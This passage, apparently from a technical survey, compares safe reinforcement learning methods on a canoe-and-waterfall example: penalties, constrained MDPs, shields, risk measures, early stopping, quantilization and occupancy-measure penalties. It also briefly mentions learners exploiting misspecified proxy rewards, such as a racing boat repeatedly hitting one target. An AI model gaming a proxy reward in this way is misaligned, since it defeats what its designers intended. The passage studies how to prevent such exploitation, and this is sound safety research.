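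*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how high a penalty must be for the best policy to avoid unsafe states altogether. In its framework an unsafe state is permanent, and the learner receives $-C$ on every step after reaching one. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. At best, the learner gets $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. After a safe action, it can get at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action is better if

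$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 4, a discount factor of 0.95 and $H = 5$, a penalty of 1.2 units per step is enough. But the argument assumes that a learner in a safe state can stay safe forever. No canoeist can do that on this river, so no penalty will prevent every fall. On the slow bank, raising the penalty above 644 changes nothing.

*ROSARL* (2023) removes the need for the designer to choose a penalty. Its learner estimates one from the rewards and values it has encountered so far, and applies it whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The size of the penalty depends on what it takes to make avoiding unsafe states worthwhile, which may have little to do with how bad those states are. On the slow bank, a learner that put avoiding falls before everything else would always paddle back.

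Even a penalty of the right size may have little effect on a learner that rarely experiences it. With a penalty of 1,000 units per fall, always paddling back is better than aiming for −1 by 0.17 units per step. But a canoeist who aims for −1 falls only about once in 1,715 steps, so more than half of 1,000-step trips contain no fall. On those trips, aiming for −1 looks better, with an average position of 0.52 against 0.21. A learner would need roughly 90,000 steps of each policy before the true difference was twice the random error in its estimate.

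A simulator can supply the missing examples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study rare events in language model output, where estimating a probability by sampling and counting would take too many samples. They search for an altered model that produces the event more often, then correct the count for the alteration. For events with a probability below one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings they could verify best. On the river, this would mean simulating turbulence that pushes downstream more often and giving each fall less weight. The method requires a simulator with known probabilities, which a learner with only a record of past trips doesn't have.

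Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe two tasks in which a penalty failed. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road where it risks slipping into an unsafe state. In the other, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. Despite what they call a strong penalty, the learned policies ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs on the roads and 99.2% near the well. They explain that frequent gains outweighed the bad outcomes in the learner's estimates. A larger penalty might have helped, but nobody could have known the right size beforehand.

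The right penalty size also varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 on several simulated tasks to find which kept enough of the original return. On a task in which a car drives to a series of goals, even the smallest penalty lowered the return too much.

### A limit on the fall rate

Many designers would find it easier to say how many falls they can accept than what each one costs. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average position under policy $\pi$, $F(\pi)$ its fall rate, and $d$ the highest acceptable fall rate. The problem is then

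$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\pi) \le d.$$

A task of this form is a *constrained Markov decision process*. The usual way to solve it is to combine the two parts into a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\big(F(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the learner maximises average position minus $\lambda$ units per fall. The multiplier is therefore the penalty per fall again, but the algorithm finds its value by raising $\lambda$ when the fall rate is above the limit and lowering $\lambda$ when it is below.

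| Limit (falls per 100 steps) | Best policy on the slow bank | Average position | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Aim for 1, always drift, or any policy tied with them | 1.14 | 0 |
| 1.02 | Aim for 1 | 1.14 | 0 to 28 |
| 0.5 | Aim for 0 on 76% of steps and for 1 on 24% | 1.00 | 28 |
| 0.34 | Aim for 0 | 0.95 | 28 to 154 |
| 0.1 | Aim for −1 on 85% of steps and for 0 on 15% | 0.58 | 154 |
| 0.01005 | Always paddle back | 0.21 | 644 or more |
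| 0.005 | None | – | Grows without end |

A loose limit does not discourage pointless falls. At 10 falls per 100 steps, the drifter is within the limit and the multiplier is zero, so the learner gains nothing by aiming for 1 instead. A designer can combine a small penalty to break ties with a limit to cap the rate.

The mixtures in the table cause a different problem. With a limit of 0.5, the learner needs a multiplier of 28. Just below 28, the canoeist aims for 1 and breaks the limit, and just above it, aims for 0 and gives up position unnecessarily. At exactly 28, the two policies and all their mixtures tie, so the reward does not determine the right mixture.

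*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that some constrained tasks cannot be solved by any fixed weighting of rewards. In the paper's example, an agent moves between a central place and two outposts. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. If one outpost has a higher weight, the agent neglects the other, and if the weights are equal, it has no reason to divide its time evenly.

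They train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and they keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent is in use. Suppose the canoeist reviews the record every 1,000 steps, and the multiplier goes up by 1 for each fall above five and down by 1 for each fall below five. While the multiplier is under 28, the canoeist aims for 1 and falls about 10.2 times per review, so the multiplier rises by 5.2. Once it is over 28, the canoeist aims for 0 and falls about 3.4 times, so it drops by 1.6. The canoeist therefore spends $1.6/(1.6 + 5.2)$, or 24%, of the time aiming for 1, which is the share in the table. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this kind of adjustment meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer stops adjusting and keeps the last multiplier.

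The swing around 28 is harmless on the slow bank, where the canoeist switches between two known policies. It causes more trouble when a neural network has to relearn its behaviour each time. Researchers usually test this on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that record a cost separately from the reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on eight of its tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. The slope of the curve is the return gained per extra unit of cost, which on the slow bank is 28, 154 or 644. They found that the slopes differed between tasks and between cost limits within a task, so a result at one cost limit is weak evidence about another. They also compared two common rules for adjusting the multiplier,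 and neither was consistently better.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute the instability to the multiplier, which shrinks once the policy is within the limit, so the reward dominates and the policy moves back out. Their method adds a second multiplier that does not shrink. Whenever the method predicts that an action will break the limit, it samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it. The table compares their version of soft actor-critic with the ordinary Lagrangian version on a two-legged walking robot with a speed limit.

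| Cost limit | Ordinary: reward | Ordinary: cost | With guidance: reward | With guidance: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 921 | 27.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 1,230 | 23.4 | 2,790 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 578 | 10.4 | 2,601 | 0.1 |

The ordinary version exceeded every limit and still earned less reward. With a limit of 25, its average cost exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks tested, while the guided version stayed within it on all eight.

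The worst case was a running robot called HalfCheetah, on which the ordinary version had an average cost of 195.3 and the guided version 0.0. The ordinary version's standard deviation was 389.3, about twice its mean. One would expect this if one of the five training runs produced a robot that broke the speed limit almost all the time and the other four produced robots that rarely did. Ranked by average reward alone, the ordinary version would have come first among the seven methods on this task, probably because of that one robot.

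A trip can exceed a limit even when the average stays within it. On one navigation task, the guided version had an average cost of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7, so some runs very probably went over 25. On the slow bank, a canoeist who aims for 0 has an average of 3.4 falls per 1,000 steps, but about nine in the worst 1% of trips.

### Taking strokes away

A *shield* removes actions that are too risky before the learner can choose them. The 2026 version of the canoeist task, in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a shield to its large penalty for each fall, whose size the paper doesn't give. The shield enforces the paper's safety rule, which is to reach the last square before the waterfall without falling first. The method builds the shield from a fixed record of past trips, in three steps:

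1. It estimates the probability of each outcome of each stroke and puts an interval around it. The intervals are wide enough that all the true probabilities lie inside them with at least 90% confidence. After $N$ tries of a stroke, the interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$ to either side, where $\delta$ is that outcome's share of the 10% allowance for error. If the river has about 600 possible outcomes in total, this is 22 percentage points after 100 tries and 7 after 1,000.
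2. Working backwards from the edge and the waterfall, it finds the lowest probability of satisfying the rule that the intervals allow after each stroke, assuming the canoeist acts as safely as possible from then on.
3. It removes every stroke for which this probability is 80% or less, which corresponds to a risk threshold of 0.2. If no stroke on a square passes, it keeps the safest one and any others that come close.

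The researchers added this shield to SPIBB and to Hans and Udluft's uncertainty penalty, the two kinds of method that Scholl and colleagues had compared on the same river. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the mean return and the mean of the worst ten runs (the worst 1%). The shield helped most with small records, and the gain was generally larger in the worst 1% than in the mean. With large records, the shielded and unshielded versions had similar results. Some of the worst results on the river were below −60, so the researchers cut them off the main chart.

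The paper infers safety from these returns instead of counting falls. It correctly reasons that a negative return means a policy can reach an unsafe state, but a positive return doesn't mean the policy can't.

How much protection the threshold gives can be calculated if the shield has the exact probabilities. From any square short of the edge, the canoeist can reach the edge without falling by avoiding strokes that might end in a fall. A stroke's risk under the rule is therefore just its immediate chance of a fall. On the slow bank, a threshold of 0.2 allows strokes with a 1/7 chance of a fall and removes those with 2/7 or more. A canoeist rewarded only for position could still drift at position 2, hold at 3 and paddle back at 4, and would fall on 5.1% of steps. With a threshold of 0.1, only position 4 would still carry any risk. The fall rate would drop to 1.02%, the same as aiming for 1,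 with no loss of position. (Both figures assume that the shield also checks strokes at position 4, where the canoeist has already satisfied the rule.)

The shield helps less on the rest of the river. The policy that maximises position falls on 7.8% of steps. About five in six of those falls happen on the last square of lane 3, where the canoeist is already paddling back as hard as possible, so the shield cannot substitute a safer stroke. To prevent these falls, it would have to keep the canoeist off that square, but the rule requires reaching such a square. Only the penalty in the reward gives the canoeist a reason to stay away. This may be partly why the shield made little difference once the learner had plenty of data.

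According to the paper, a shield can reduce reward because it rules out strokes based on their worst case, which may exclude one with a high reward and a small risk. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as data accumulates, since narrower intervals let more strokes through. For this reason, the shielded version of the original policy did worse with more data in some of the paper's tests.

A shield's effect also depends on how far ahead it looks. Brorholt and colleagues built a shield that updates its probability estimates during training, and tested it on the tasks where the penalty had failed. On the two roads, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead had no effect, and 40.1% of runs still ended in an unsafe state. Shields that looked 100 or more steps ahead cut this to zero, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Near the gravity well, the standard version cut unsafe runs from 99.2%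 to about 4% and the reward from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities allowed a similar share of unsafe runs, 4.5%, but the reward was 19.86, so much of the lost reward was due to having to estimate the probabilities.

Other recent tests also favour shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a shield to whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. On a large driving map, learning the shield during training led to 87% fewer violations than the same learner had without a shield, and 83% fewer than a version that used a multiplier. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no violations on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, and returns were at least as high as with the comparison methods. A filter that relied on a learned estimate allowed some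 violations.

The slippery cliff in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the canoeist's situation. An agent without a shield settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. Agents with shields set to a risk of 1% or 0.1% had few violations and earned a high reward early on. A shield can therefore speed up learning when failures also reduce reward, because the agent spends less time failing.

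A designer may prefer to limit the risk over a whole run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets safety bounds between 0.1% and 5% for tasks of 40 to 1,000 steps. On the slow bank, even a canoeist who always paddles back has nearly a 10% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 steps. The canoeist could not meet a 1% bound there on any trip much longer than 100 steps.

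### Risk measures

A designer may instead keep the reward and have the learner maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst trips rather than over all of them. A policy that scores 10 on every trip then ranks above one that averages 11 overall but only 4 over its worst 20% of trips. Maximising CVaR usually reduces the variation in return because improving trips that were already good does not raise it.

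But CVaR only summarises the reward it is given. On the slow bank, the drifter and the canoeist who aims for 1 have the same mean, variance, CVaR and any other summary of the position reward, although one of them falls nine times as often.

CVaR also gives the canoeist no reason to be more cautious. Aiming for 1 makes low positions less likely than aiming for 0 does, so its CVaR is at least as high at every level. A canoeist who worries only about bad scores would still aim for 1, or drift, rather than aim for 0.

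A direct penalty on variation can reduce falls, but only as a side effect. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* adds a multiple of the standard deviation at each step to the objective the learner minimises. Applied to the river's own randomness, this criterion ranks always paddling back above aiming for 1 once the multiple exceeds about 1.1. It does so because a boat that stays near the start has a low but steady position, and the canoeist rarely falls as a result. The criterion still rates the drifter and the canoeist who aims for 1 equally.

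A risk measure becomes useful once it includes falls. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds a running total of costs to the state and penalises trips that exceed a limit. With the right settings, this is equivalent to limiting the CVaR of the cost. A designer could use it to limit the number of falls in the worst 1% of trips, which a limit on the average rate doesn't control.

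### Knowing what to forbid

A common objection to all these methods is that the designer has to know beforehand what to penalise or forbid, and that a designer who knew falls mattered would have included them in the reward. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* explicitly assumes that someone supplies a list of unsafe states.

Naming a harm is much easier than choosing a penalty for it. A designer may leave falls out of the reward because nobody can say whether the penalty should be 20 units or 200, yet have no doubt that the waterfall belongs on a list of places to avoid. A learner can also work out which actions lead to a named harm. In the driving task, the learned shield correctly rated manoeuvres towards a military zone, or past a school during school hours, as likely to break the rules, but the researchers still had to specify which places and times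 were off limits.

The reply is convincing for the canoeist, since the stated aim of the task already mentions falling. It is much weaker for harms that nobody thought of. The designers of the robot that scratched a patient's itch could have limited its force, and the people who trained the racing boat could have forbidden it to hit the same target twice. Both rules are easy to write once someone has seen what went wrong. Adding them then is usually soon enough in a simulator, but a real patient would already have been hurt.

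## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

A designer who never thought of waterfalls can't penalise or forbid them, but may still suspect that a reward based on position leaves something out, and can limit how hard the learner optimises it. Most methods of this kind require either an estimate of how wrong the reward could be or a policy already known to be acceptable.

### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the next step could lower the true reward. Their rule assumes the designer can put an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

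Suppose the learner's next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. The least favourable true reward within the limit leans a further $\theta$ away from the step, so the angle between them is $\varphi + \theta$. This reward falls if the total exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

For a proxy scaled to length 1, $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance between the old and new occupancy measures. The learner can therefore check the condition without knowing the true reward, and it stops at the first step that meets it. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed.)

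On the slow bank, a learner starts by always paddling back. It gains 0.99 units of position per unit of distance as it shifts to aiming for −1, then 0.84 as it shifts to aiming for 0, and 0.27 as it shifts to aiming for 1. With a true penalty of 100 per fall, the correct angle is 45 degrees.

| Assumed largest angle | Gain needed to continue | Where the learner stops | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
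| 10° | 0.17 | Aim for 1 | 0.12 |
| 45° | 0.71 | Aim for 0 | 0.61 |
| 60° | 0.87 | Aim for −1 | 0.46 |
| 85° | 0.996 | Always paddle back | 0.20 |

The learner stops in the best place for any assumed angle between 16 and 57 degrees. Because the example plots only position and falls, limiting the angle amounts to limiting the penalty, and these two angles correspond to penalties of 28 and 154. The example makes the method look better than it is, since a designer who hadn't thought of falls wouldn't have included them as an axis. In real use, the learner measures distance between full occupancy measures, so the designer doesn't have to list possible harms but does have to guess an angle in a space that nobody can visualise.

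Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the small random tasks they had used to measure how often the true reward drops. It prevented the drop every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of task, which they found somewhat surprising. The rule stops optimisation as soon as one of the possible true rewards is about to fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. Without the rule, the true reward dropped in only 19.3% of cases, so in the other four-fifths the rule could only lose reward. The losses were smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

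If the designer sets the angle too low, the result can be as bad as with no limit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

### Drawing from the better options

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Laidlaw and colleagues list as an alternative to their own method, replaces the search for the best option with a random draw. The designer starts from a reference distribution over options, ranks the options by proxy reward, and draws one from the top fraction $q$. Let $p(o)$ be the reference probability of option $o$, and let $c(o) \geq 0$ be a cost that the proxy ignores. Restricting the draw to the top fraction multiplies an option's probability by at most $1/q$, so

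$$\Pr(o) \le \frac{p(o)}{q}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_o p(o)\,c(o).$$

The expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference's, whatever the cost may be.

Suppose the options are the habits of 100 paddlers on the slow bank. Ninety-nine always paddle back, and one always drifts. A designer who picks the paddler with the best average position gets the drifter, who falls 9.18 times per 100 steps. A designer who instead picks at random from the top 10% gets the drifter one time in ten, for an average of 0.93 falls per 100 steps. The average across all 100 paddlers is 0.102 falls, so the bound is ten times that, or 1.02.

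The guarantee is useful only if the reference's hidden harm would still be acceptable after being multiplied. The method also can't find anything better than what the reference already does some of the time. The designer has to make one draw for the whole trip, because with a fresh draw from the better half of the strokes at each step, a given sequence of ten strokes could become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference.

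### Penalising time in unfamiliar places

Small changes in strokes add up in the same way when a learner is merely encouraged to stay near a reference policy. Developers of language models commonly penalise differences between the new model's action probabilities and the old one's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing occupancy measures instead.

A penalty based on the share of changed strokes can be small even when the change makes falls much more frequent. For example, a canoeist who always paddles back along the slow bank might switch to paddling right on one stroke in 20, whichever square the canoe is on. Only a fall can return the canoe to the slow bank, so it gradually crosses the river. An exact calculation on the 25-square grid puts it in the other lanes 73% of the time. It is on the last square before the waterfall about 39 times as often as before, and it goes over about once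 in 75 steps instead of once in 9,947. The proxy reward still improves, because the average position rises from 0.21 to 0.60.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same thing in the glucose simulator. A policy that was slightly more likely to give slightly less insulin looked close to the reference policy at each decision, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

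Their own penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence* between occupancy measures. Writing $\mu_\pi$ for the new policy's occupancy measure and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's, it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice for language models, averages the logarithm of the ratio. If the new policy visits a square 100 times as often as the reference, the logarithm is only 4.6, while the chi-squared divergence counts the full 100. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalises the new policy much more for going where the reference rarely goes, which is where a good correlation between proxy and true reward gives the least assurance.

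The chi-squared divergence also leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be the new policy's gains over the reference in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference. Now take the standardised proxy reward minus $r$ times the standardised true reward. Under the reference, this difference has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift such a mean by at most the standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $\tilde G - rG$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, which rearranges to

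$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

A learner that keeps the right-hand side at zero or above can't do worse than the reference policy. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect and nearly as large as $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when it is weak.

Because nobody can compute the divergence directly in a large simulator, ORPO trains a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference's, and uses its outputs to estimate the ratio. The table gives median true scores over five runs, using the best strength found for each penalty. The reference scores differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the table's figures are comparable only with each other.

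| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
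| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, the learner did about 25 times worse than the reference in traffic and 8 times worse on glucose. Penalties on actions prevented this but hardly improved on the reference in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than the reference on glucose. The chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the reference on all four control tasks. It achieved about 85% of the gain available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic task. On the tomato task it beat the learner trained on the true reward, so that learner's result isn't a strict upper limit.

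The written answers have no separate occupancy result because each answer is a single decision that leads to no later state, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ when developers train models over many turns or with tools.

The guarantee protects against doing worse than the reference policy but doesn't ensure any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. A learner that strictly followed the bound would therefore have no incentive to leave the reference policy.

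### Preparing for the worst true reward

ORPO subtracts a penalty from one fixed proxy. Liu and colleagues instead ask which policy does best under the least favourable reward that could still be the true one. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, with a fixed mean and standard deviation there. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, R).$$

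The inner minimum ranges over a huge set of rewards, but it has an exact solution. Any reward in the set, once standardised, equals $r$ times the standardised proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder $W$ that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary who picks the true reward can choose only $W$. The total shift away from the reference has squared size $\chi^2$, and the part that lies along the proxy accounts for $\tilde G^2$ of it. The most damaging $W$ penalises everything that is left, so the learner has to maximise

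$$r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues give a longer derivation of this formula, using Lagrange multipliers. The mean and standard deviation drop out because they don't affect the ranking of policies.

For a policy that raises the proxy reward, this formula and the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues both reach zero when $\tilde G^2 = (1-r^2)\chi^2$, so they guarantee that the same policies are no worse than the reference. For example, with a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee holds as long as $\chi^2$ is at most 1.56. The two methods rank policies differently because only the formula from Liu and colleagues gives the exact worst case.

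Karwowski and colleagues derive a similar objective from their limit on the angle. It is the movement along the proxy's direction minus $\tan\theta$ times the sideways movement. Dividing the formula above by $r$ gives the same form, with $r$ in place of $\cos\theta$. But their objective counts every square equally, while the correlation-based version treats a square as further away the less often the reference visits it.

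Experiments by Liu and colleagues did not support the theoretical advice that a designer who is unsure of the correlation should assume a low one. The reasoning behind the advice is that a policy that passes the test at 0.3 also passes at 0.7. They trained policies at nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9, on the traffic, tomato, pandemic and glucose tasks, and only 13 of the 36 policies beat the reference on the true reward. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, every policy trained at 0.6 or below did worse than the reference, and every policy trained at a higher setting did better.

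All 36 policies scored below zero in the worst case, so the theorem certifies none of them. The training is probably the cause, because the reference policy's worst-case score is zero by construction and a learner that solved the problem properly could not score lower. The worst-case score was still a useful guide, since the four settings that Liu and colleagues chose by it all beat the reference.

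The theorem also does not cover any policy that visits states the reference policy never visits. The network that estimates the ratio should output a very large value in those states, but Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's network had too little training to do so reliably, so they trained theirs for longer. Their network detected no unfamiliar states in the pandemic and glucose tasks, though they acknowledge that it may have missed some. A canoeist who always paddles back is on the last square once in 1,421 steps, so a network trained on those trips would have very few examples of the most important square.

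### Reading the reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and the reward may mean little outside them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde w$ stands for the written reward and $w$ for a candidate true reward, the assumption is

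$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \bar J_w(\tilde w)\big),$$

where $\bar J_w(\tilde w)$ is the true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by optimising $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

Their test case is a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and the training map contains grass and dirt but no lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on that map, so the robot can't infer from the written reward which one the designer meant. On a new map with lava, the robot is unsure how bad lava is, so it plans cautiously and goes round it, whereas a robot that took the reward literally would drive straight through.

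The method can also handle a measurement that stops working. In another version, two sensors always agree during training, and the designer bases the reward on one of them. On the new map, one sensor reads some squares as grass while the other reads them as the target. The cautious robot heads for a target on which both agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the method did substantially better than obeying the given reward literally, including in versions where the designer had never built a detector for lava.

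*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious: maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole trip, or comparing each state with a baseline. The calculation takes a lot of computing power, because normalising the probabilities means solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, one of which treats the behaviour that the written reward produces as demonstrations by the designer.

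Whether this would help the canoeist depends on which stretch of river the designer had in mind when writing the reward. Suppose the true penalty for a fall is either 0 or 100 units, with equal probability, and the designer could have written the reward with or without the 100-unit penalty. If the designer was thinking of a stretch without a waterfall, both rewards lead to the same paddling there, so the probability that falls matter stays at 50%, and a cautious canoeist keeps back from the edge.

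Now suppose the designer wrote the reward for the slow bank, including the waterfall, and expected the canoeist to aim for 1 under a position reward and for 0 if the reward also penalised falls. With scores per step and $\beta = 5$, a designer who cared about falls would have left out the penalty only 8% of the time, against 72% for one who didn't care, so the probability that falls matter drops to 10%. This inference is reasonable but wrong if the designer forgot the penalty. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer never considered, but it can make matters worse when the designer considered a situation and made a mistake.

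### Giving doubtful rewards less weight

Singha discounts rewards by two measures of disagreement. For each action, five value estimates give an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma_m$, and the three simulated raters give a second spread, $\sigma_h$. The learner then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

With Singha's settings, $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, an action worth 10 keeps its full value if all the raters agree and drops to 5 if their spread is 1.

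In the main test, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 and can collect a proxy reward of 4 at each of three traps that the true reward penalises. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learner visited traps about 4,290 times and Singha's about 274. Disagreement among the value estimates and disagreement among the raters both seem to contribute. On a smaller grid, the full method cut trap visits from about 16 to almost none, compared with 4 using only the value estimates and 9 using only the raters. When the method measured disagreement but didn't discount the reward, there were 13.5 visits.

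The setup explains part of this success, since one simulated rater was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. It is also unclear how well the agent performed the task. On the smallest grid, its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it reached the goal, but its true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step.

Singha proves that the learner's value estimates converge, but this does not guarantee safety. The formula also favours strokes the raters disagree about when values are negative. Two strokes worth −50 each should be equally attractive, but if the raters disagree by 1 about one of them, its score becomes −25 and the learner prefers it. In the version of the river where the reward is position minus 5, every value is negative, so the canoeist would seek out the strokes the raters disagree about most.

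### Where the correlation comes from

The common objection to these methods is that they replace one unknown with another. A designer who can't say what the proxy reward leaves out may not be able to say how well it correlates with the true reward either, and a new task may have no acceptable policy to start from.

Laidlaw and colleagues reply that designers choose proxies with some typical behaviour in mind, so a positive correlation under that behaviour is natural to expect. When a program learns the reward from human ratings, people rate the behaviour of a known policy, and a reward that predicts those ratings well should correlate with the true reward under that policy. This is a convincing reason to expect a correlation, but it gives little help in estimating its size. Under their theory, if the reference policy is close to the best possible, any policy that passes the test is at least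 as close.

To estimate the correlation, Liu and colleagues suggest having experts score a sample of the reference policy's steps, computing the correlation from those scores, and using the lower end of a confidence interval. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor ORPO has a principled way to choose the correlation when it is unknown. As a longer-term alternative, they propose looking for the policy that comes closest to the best across all possible correlations.

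Expert scores would work well for frequent faults and badly for rare ones. With a penalty of 100 per fall, position and the true reward have a correlation of 0.75 for a canoeist who always paddles back. The correlation is below 1 only because of the last square, the only place from which that canoeist can fall. A random sample of 500 steps has a 70% chance of missing that square. Position then matches the experts' scores on every step, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the confidence interval has no width. Both ORPO and the worst-case method would remove their penalty, leaving the learner free to maximise position. The designer could get the right figure by deliberately having experts score some steps on the last square and weighting those scores to reflect how rarely the canoeist is there, but would first have to suspect a problem with that square.
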